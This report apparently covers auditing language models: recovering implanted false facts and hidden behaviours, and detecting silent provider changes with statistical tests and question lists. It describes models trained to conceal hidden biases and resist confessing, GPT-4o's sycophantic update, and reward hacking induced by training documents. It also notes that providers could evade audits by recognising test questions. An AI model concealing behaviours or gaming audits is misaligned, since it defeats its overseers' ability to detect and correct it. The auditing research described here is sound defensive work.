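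Adding one web text to the training data for every ten invented documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace almost at once but also learned the false facts less well, while the other two models retained more of both the trace and the false facts.

The strong trace is therefore partly a product of how researchers build test models. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Slocum and colleagues' recommended recipe already uses one web text for each invented document. It also begins each document with a short tag that the model doesn't learn to produce, so that the model learns the content without learning to bring it up. They found that these precautions made the fact come up less often without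 greatly weakening the belief. Anyone who wants to hide a false fact could take the same precautions.

Diluting the training hides less than these results suggested, however. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores that the two models give to every possible next token:

Δ(w) = z_tuned(w) − z_original(w)

Their method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most at each of 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, then lists the tokens it recorded most often. A small, steady rise in the score for "cake" therefore counts even if the word remains too improbable for the model ever to write it. The method found more relevant words than the comparison of internal activity did at every dilution, up to two web texts per invented document. An investigating model also did better with the method's list.

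Kocher and colleagues also tested a Llama 3.3 70B model that had been trained to hold 52 invented beliefs about what AI training rewards, then trained further to conceal them. The most frequent tokens, which included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", related to at least a third of the beliefs. An auditor would still have to infer from "chocolate" that the model believes training rewards recipes for including it. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a belief about reassuring users that mathematics is hard. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text, so the choice of text also mattered.

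### Recovering the false claims themselves

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, went further and had the models write out what they had learned. They removed the chat format, began with nothing or with a single word such as "The", and chose each next token with a weight proportional to

P_tuned(w)² / P_original(w)

Suppose the original model gives "time" a probability of 0.2 and "Relyvrio", a drug, a probability of 0.001, while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.2 and 0.04. Normally, the fine-tuned model is five times as likely to produce "time" as "Relyvrio". With the new weights, 0.2 for "time" and 1.6 for "Relyvrio", "Relyvrio" is eight times as likely. To keep the text readable, a filter excludes tokens less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most probable token.

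Another model read 50 such texts from each model and summarised what the training had taught. For 16 of 20 models with implanted facts, the summary contained at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the invented documents. Minder and colleagues had used the same fine-tuned models, and the comparison of internal activity averaged only 2.4 on the same scale of 1 to 5. The new method needs the full list of output probabilities from both models, which few commercial services provide.

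An auditor who has only the fine-tuned model could still learn something about the implanted fact. Brzozowski and colleagues tested this by dropping both the comparison and the filter and having the model write from a vague opening. The average score was 2.8 for Gemma 3 1B and 3.1 for Qwen3 32B, compared with about 4.5 and 4.4 for the best settings that used the original model. The main tests did not vary the share of ordinary text in the training, so a fact mixed with a lot of ordinary text might be harder to recover.

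*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines weak evidence from each document in a machine-written collection to test whether a developer trained a model on that collection. This method worked better than four earlier ones on a small model trained ten times on each of 10,000 documents. But the auditor must already have the suspected documents, and the ten repetitions make them unusually easy to recognise.

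### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on invented documents reporting that a fictional model, PRISM-4, showed the behaviour. They then told each model that it was PRISM-4. The second group thus learned a false fact about itself and acted on it. They also gave every model either weaker or stronger training not to confess to its behaviour.

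The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one extra tool at a time. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. None of the tools compared the target model with the original. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many openings of plain text for the target model to continue.

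Most of that gain came from the document-trained models, where the tool's success rate was 87 per cent after the weaker training not to confess and 83 per cent after the stronger. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, no tool added more than 2.1 points to chat alone. Document-trained models are apparently easy to audit because, when given plain text to continue, they produce something like their training documents. The high success rates may therefore depend more on how researchers planted the behaviour than on the behaviour itself.

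Tools that inspect internal activity helped less. On document-trained models with the weaker training, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but with the stronger training they lowered it. One of the better tools came from *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. With it, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs on one model, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. The investigator often left good tools unused, and never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the automatic openings.

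### Whether a consistent falsehood is harder to notice

A ROME edit often leaves contradictions that a user can catch, but document training leaves fewer of them. The cake model gives the wrong temperature, programs the oven to match and cites invented evidence when a user objects. A standard probe for truth labels many implanted claims true, so it would falsely reassure an auditor who relied on it. A well-integrated falsehood is very likely harder to notice for someone who sees only the answers and doesn't know the subject.

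For an auditor with the original model, however, the evidence so far suggests that the false facts that take hold most easily are also easier to recover. In Brzozowski and colleagues' results, the average recovery score was 4.9 for a false story about the approval of the drug Relyvrio and 4.4 for one about a Kansas vote, both plausible events of that kind. It was 4.1 for Roman concrete and 3.7 for an egregious claim about comments in program code. Five topics are too few to settle the matter, and the drug story may simply contain more names and numbers to recover. Reducing the number of invented documents also weakened both the belief and its trace, so the strengths of the two are partly linked.

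How consistently a model applies an implanted fact and how easily the edit is detected don't always go together, as the recipe with web text and the hidden tag shows. Detection seems to depend more on how narrow the training was. A direct test would implant the same facts with different amounts of ordinary text, measure belief in each model, and have auditors who don't know the facts search every model for them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that the method sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially when the claim is implausible, which is another reason to measure belief each time.

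### Collateral changes

The most visible side effect is that the model brings up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained on the false story about Relyvrio what to consider when choosing a career in health policy, and it mentioned the drug in its answer. Web text and the hidden tag made this much rarer, but the model still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did. Asking the model whether it held any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted fact, because the invented documents often described it as surprising.

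The training also taught the models unintended details. The model that wrote the documents had reused an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, in unrelated stories. Brzozowski and colleagues found her name in models for all five topics, as the name of a baking researcher, a drug regulator and an archaeological chemist, among others. Their method amplifies such traces, so the name would normally appear less often. But Slocum and colleagues give an example of an ordinary answer, about writing a novel, in which a Dr. Rodriguez reviews the Relyvrio results.

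*What happens when you train models on false facts* looks for damage to unrelated knowledge. It applies a probe to 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", and reports the average probability of truth that the probe gives to true and false ones. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Further training | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
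| False baking advice | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| An invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that varies by location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Neutral dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant answers | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Real mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The post concludes that training on false facts in particular weakens a model's distinction between true and false. The last row makes this doubtful, because real mathematics problems narrowed the gap more than the false baking advice did. Training on unfamiliar material may explain part of the effect. The probe measures internal activity, so a narrower gap doesn't mean that the model would give wrong answers about China. Unrelated beliefs also shifted in the 3B model, but mostly stayed the same in the 8B model.

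Training on documents can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. In preliminary experiments for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that merely discuss its tendency to cheat on training tasks could make it cheat more or less often.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their document-trained models for side effects and found that they kept 95.4 per cent of the original's ability to follow instructions. The models sometimes invented facts, such as their own number of parameters, or strayed off topic. An earlier version had a worse, unintended fault. In 20.3 per cent of sampled conversations, it went on to write the user's next message. An error in the data for the stronger training not to confess caused this, and correcting it cut the rate in the worst model from 66.3 to 0.6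 per cent on a targeted test.

These measurements don't include a flip rate for ordinary facts, which Zhang and colleagues reported after training on a single false answer. Running their questions before and after document training would show whether a well-integrated falsehood damages more or less of the model's other knowledge than training on a single false answer does.

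## Monitoring a model that can be reached only through its provider

People who use a commercial chatbot see only its answers. They can't inspect its weights or verify a signed model file, because they never receive the file, and they have no copy of the original model to compare it with. The provider can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the serving software without telling them, and companies have confirmed several such changes since 2025. Statistical tests can detect many changes from the answers alone, some for a few dollars a year, but the main studies of these tests did not include knowledge edits. Random questions would almost never find a single edited fact, so an auditor has to choose the questions carefully.

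### Changes that companies have confirmed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update involved further training, which changes the weights, and included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Results from the company's tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. That Sunday night, it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the harm, and the next day it began to restore the old model. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred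 to the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again.

The May 2025 change at xAI affected only Grok's instructions. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025) and promised to publish Grok's prompts (IT-Online). In July, xAI removed another directive after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

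Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces Claude's problems in August and September 2025 to three overlapping bugs in the serving software. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

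A similar case followed in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. LeadDev lists three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug made the tool discard its earlier reasoning mid-session. On 16 April, a new instruction limited the text between steps to 25 words. Anthropic said that neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes did not alter the model's weights or affect the API, through which other programs use the model.

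Of these changes, only OpenAI's altered a model's weights, and none was a knowledge edit like those ROME or MEMIT makes. The unauthorised change to Grok had the most similar purpose, because somebody chose a topic and a response, but did so by changing the prompt. It also matters where an auditor runs tests, because tests of the API would have missed the changes to Claude Code, and tests of Grok outside X might well have missed the altered prompt.

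### A two-sample test, step by step

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of text from the service under test with one from a trusted reference. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights, run on the auditor's own computer. For a closed model, it has to be the same service at an earlier date, so the test can't detect changes the provider made before then.

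The auditor first picks 25 prompts. In the main experiments, each was a 100-character extract from Wikipedia, in one of five languages, with a request to continue it. The auditor collects 250 continuations from each side, about ten per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The similarity of two continuations of the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

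D = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Statisticians call this the maximum mean discrepancy. If both sides produce text in the same way, D is zero on average.

Suppose each continuation is a single word, and the reference writes "river" half the time and "lake" half the time. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The service writes "river" 90 per cent of the time and "lake" 10 per cent, so two of its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An answer from the reference matches one from the service with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. D is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

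Real samples never give a D of exactly zero, even if nothing has changed. To find out how large D can get by chance, the auditor mixes the two samples, divides them at random into two new groups and computes D again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which D is at least as large as the one observed. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the two sides differ.

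With ten samples per prompt, the test detected watermarked models and models with compressed weights in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. It also detected fine-tuning in more than half of trials after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia text. Gao and colleagues conclude that it is hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of text, and say that this may matter for model editing.

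In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as offered by one company. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't show whether a difference comes from compression, the settings for choosing tokens or a bug.

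In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had less success with the same test. On smaller models with compressed weights, it detected the change less than 20 per cent of the time and usually about 5 per cent, the rate of false alarms. On larger models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. Classifiers trained to tell the compressed model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Compression changed Llama 3 70B's MMLU score by only 0.3 points, too little to be useful in an audit. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

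For the same reasons, passing the test is weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. It points out that a pass does not guarantee that a reseller serves the real model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts and answers.

### Cheaper tests that can run every hour

A service that returns token probabilities gives an auditor much more information per question. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send only the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and compare the averages from two periods:

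S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens returned, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after. If one token moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another from −1.2 to −0.9, S is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. Shuffling the samples again shows how large S can get by chance.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. The method separated altered from original models with an average AUC of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing. The test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670 on the same models, and a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The new method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the new method, compared with $146 and $332 with the other two.

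They also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect them to stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means the listed tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule would probably miss many of the small changes the method caught in the laboratory. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

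Many services do not return token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives only one of them.

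The auditor finds such prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. At least three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints had one. To check for a change, the auditor sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones per prompt. One prompt would not be enough, because if the tie is exact, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

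This test reached an AUC of 0.9 in the laboratory. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that on 29 January 2026 Together AI had begun to answer requests for Mistral 7B Instruct using a different model, which had 14 billion parameters. Test results for the old model no longer applied to that endpoint.

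### Whether these tests would detect a knowledge edit

Neither study tested ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and it is hard to predict from their results how well their methods would detect these edits. Both methods rely on ordinary fine-tuning shifting nearly all of a model's weights a little, which affects its answer even to a meaningless prompt. Token probabilities were much worse at revealing LoRA fine-tuning than ordinary fine-tuning. One step of LoRA moved a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

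A ROME edit changes only one matrix, but the change can be large. The letter "x" probably receives only a small share of it. AlphaEdit avoids the directions of ordinary text, so its edits would probably be even harder to detect. However, even a small share might break an almost exact tie in a prompt's output. Researchers could check this with little effort by running both tests on open models before and after editing. Until somebody does, a lack of alarms from these tests is weak evidence that nobody has edited a fact.

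### What random questions miss

Asking about facts directly avoids this uncertainty, but only if the auditor asks about the right ones. If an edit has changed a share π of all facts, the chance that n random questions include at least one changed fact is

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

If one fact in 100,000 has been changed, a check of 1,000 random questions has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300,000 questions. An auditor with a complete list of the 100,000 facts could avoid repeats and would need only 95,000 questions, which is still far too many for a routine check.

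| Facts changed | Chance that 1,000 questions find one | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 2 | almost certain | 5 |

Side effects make an edit easier to find. If an edit to one fact also changes 99 others, the auditor needs 3,000 questions instead of 300,000. The last row of the table is realistic for facts close to an edit, judging by the ROME edits that Mao and colleagues tested. If the auditor knows which facts to ask about, five questions can therefore be more likely to reveal an edit than 100,000 random ones.

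The same formula applies when only some requests go to a faulty or substituted model. With Anthropic's first bug, which initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests, an auditor would have needed about 370 requests for a 95 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so hundreds of requests in one conversation might all have reached an unaffected server. Spreading requests across separate sessions and accounts would give a better sample.

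### Choosing the questions

Suppose a newsroom relies on one commercial model for background research and wants to know when the model's answers change. It could reasonably start with a list of 300 fixed questions with checked answers, and ask them every week through the same product and settings its reporters use. This would detect broad damage and any change to a listed fact, but it would miss nearly every edit to unlisted facts.

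*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to choose some of these questions. It uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the model answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. Even a wrong answer is useful if the model repeats it reliably. The researchers wanted to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Their method detected all 155 substitutions a reseller might plausibly make among 16 commercial models, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged ones. It also flagged 7 of 28 real reseller endpoints, although the researchers stress that a flag shows only an inconsistency, not its cause. A check cost about 67 cents even for GPT-6 Astra.

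The newsroom should keep its list of questions private and replace some of them regularly, since a provider could otherwise recognise them. The list should also cover some facts that share their answer with many other facts, because models lost these more often in the fine-tuning experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Questions about such facts could reveal damage from further training, but not a change to an obscure person's birthplace.

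When a provider announces a correction or a reader reports a strange answer, the newsroom can add rewordings of the question involved, questions about similar subjects and questions about other facts about the same subject. This is the most efficient part of the plan, but it can't start until somebody suspects that a particular fact has been changed.

Short questions also miss changes that appear only in longer text. The newsroom could ask for the same ten biographies every month, several times each, and have someone check each claim. Comparing the new texts with the old ones could also reveal a shift in tone or politics that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's flattering model might have passed every factual question on the list, but requests for advice would probably have revealed the flattery. Checking long texts takes much more work than checking short answers, and ten biographies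 cover very few facts.

### Repeated sampling and the alarm threshold

A model may answer the same question differently on different days even if nobody has changed it, so the newsroom has to measure this variation first. Fang and colleagues ask the reference model all the questions again and count how many answers differ. They then calculate an upper limit on the normal rate of disagreement, so that the true rate exceeds it only 1 per cent of the time. They raise the alarm if the number of changed answers in a later check would have a probability below 5 per cent when the normal rate is at that limit.

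For example, suppose 6 of the 300 answers differ when the newsroom repeats the questions on the first day. The observed rate is 2 per cent and the upper limit is about 4.8 per cent. The alarm is set at 22 changed answers because, at that upper limit, 22 or more would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, while 21 or more would occur more than 5 per cent of the time. This rule is sensible for detecting a substituted model but poor for detecting an edit. If an edit changed ten of the listed answers, the newsroom would typically see about 16 differences and conclude that nothing had happened.

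Each question therefore also needs its own check. If the model answered a question correctly eight times out of eight at the start and gets it wrong eight times out of eight now, chance is a very unlikely explanation. An unchanged model that is right with probability p would produce this pattern with probability p⁸(1 − p)⁸, which is at most 1 in 65,536. Across 300 questions, the risk of any such false alarm is below 0.5 per cent. With three answers before and three after, the limit is only 1 in 64, and 300 very uncertain questions could produce four or five false alarms in a single check.

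After recording eight answers to each question at the start, the newsroom can ask each question once a week, instead of eight times, and repeat only those whose answers have changed. This avoids most of the repetition, but it can miss a change that affects only some requests. It will also miss an edit that makes a wrong answer more likely without making it the usual one.

A weekly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will produce two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changes. Repeating the test before acting on an alarm removes most of them. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it makes small changes harder to detect.

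### A record of versions

The newsroom should save every question and answer with the date, the product, the model's version name, the settings, any instructions it supplied and, if the service returns them, the token probabilities. The newsroom can then tell roughly when an answer changed and which articles relied on the model after that date. If the provider still offers the older version, the newsroom can ask both versions the same questions. The record can't show changes from before it began, so the newsroom should start it before anyone relies on the model.

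A version name alone doesn't show whether a model's answers have changed. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Even so, a faulty update to the serving software degraded some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours under the same name. Together AI kept accepting requests for Mistral 7B after replacing it with another model.

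### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not whether they are worse. In one of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to how the service split text into tokens. A provider may also have moved the model to different hardware or corrected a mistake. If the model used to name a company's former chief executive and now names the current one, the model has improved, but the newsroom's list will still record a changed answer. A check built on a model's repeatable errors will count the correction of any of them as a mismatch.

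The newsroom therefore has to check the changed answers against sources that don't depend on the model. If most of the new answers are right, it can update its list and keep using the model. If several are wrong, it should stop using the model for that subject, test nearby facts and ask the provider what changed. The provider may not answer, and the newsroom can't use the methods that recover an edit from the weights.

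Hardware that shields a running model could give outsiders better evidence, because it can also issue a cryptographic proof of which software and weights it loaded. Users could confirm that the weights were the same as last month's, but only if the provider agreed to supply the proofs. Cai and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and found that the protected server handled 3 per cent less text when serving 64 requests at once.
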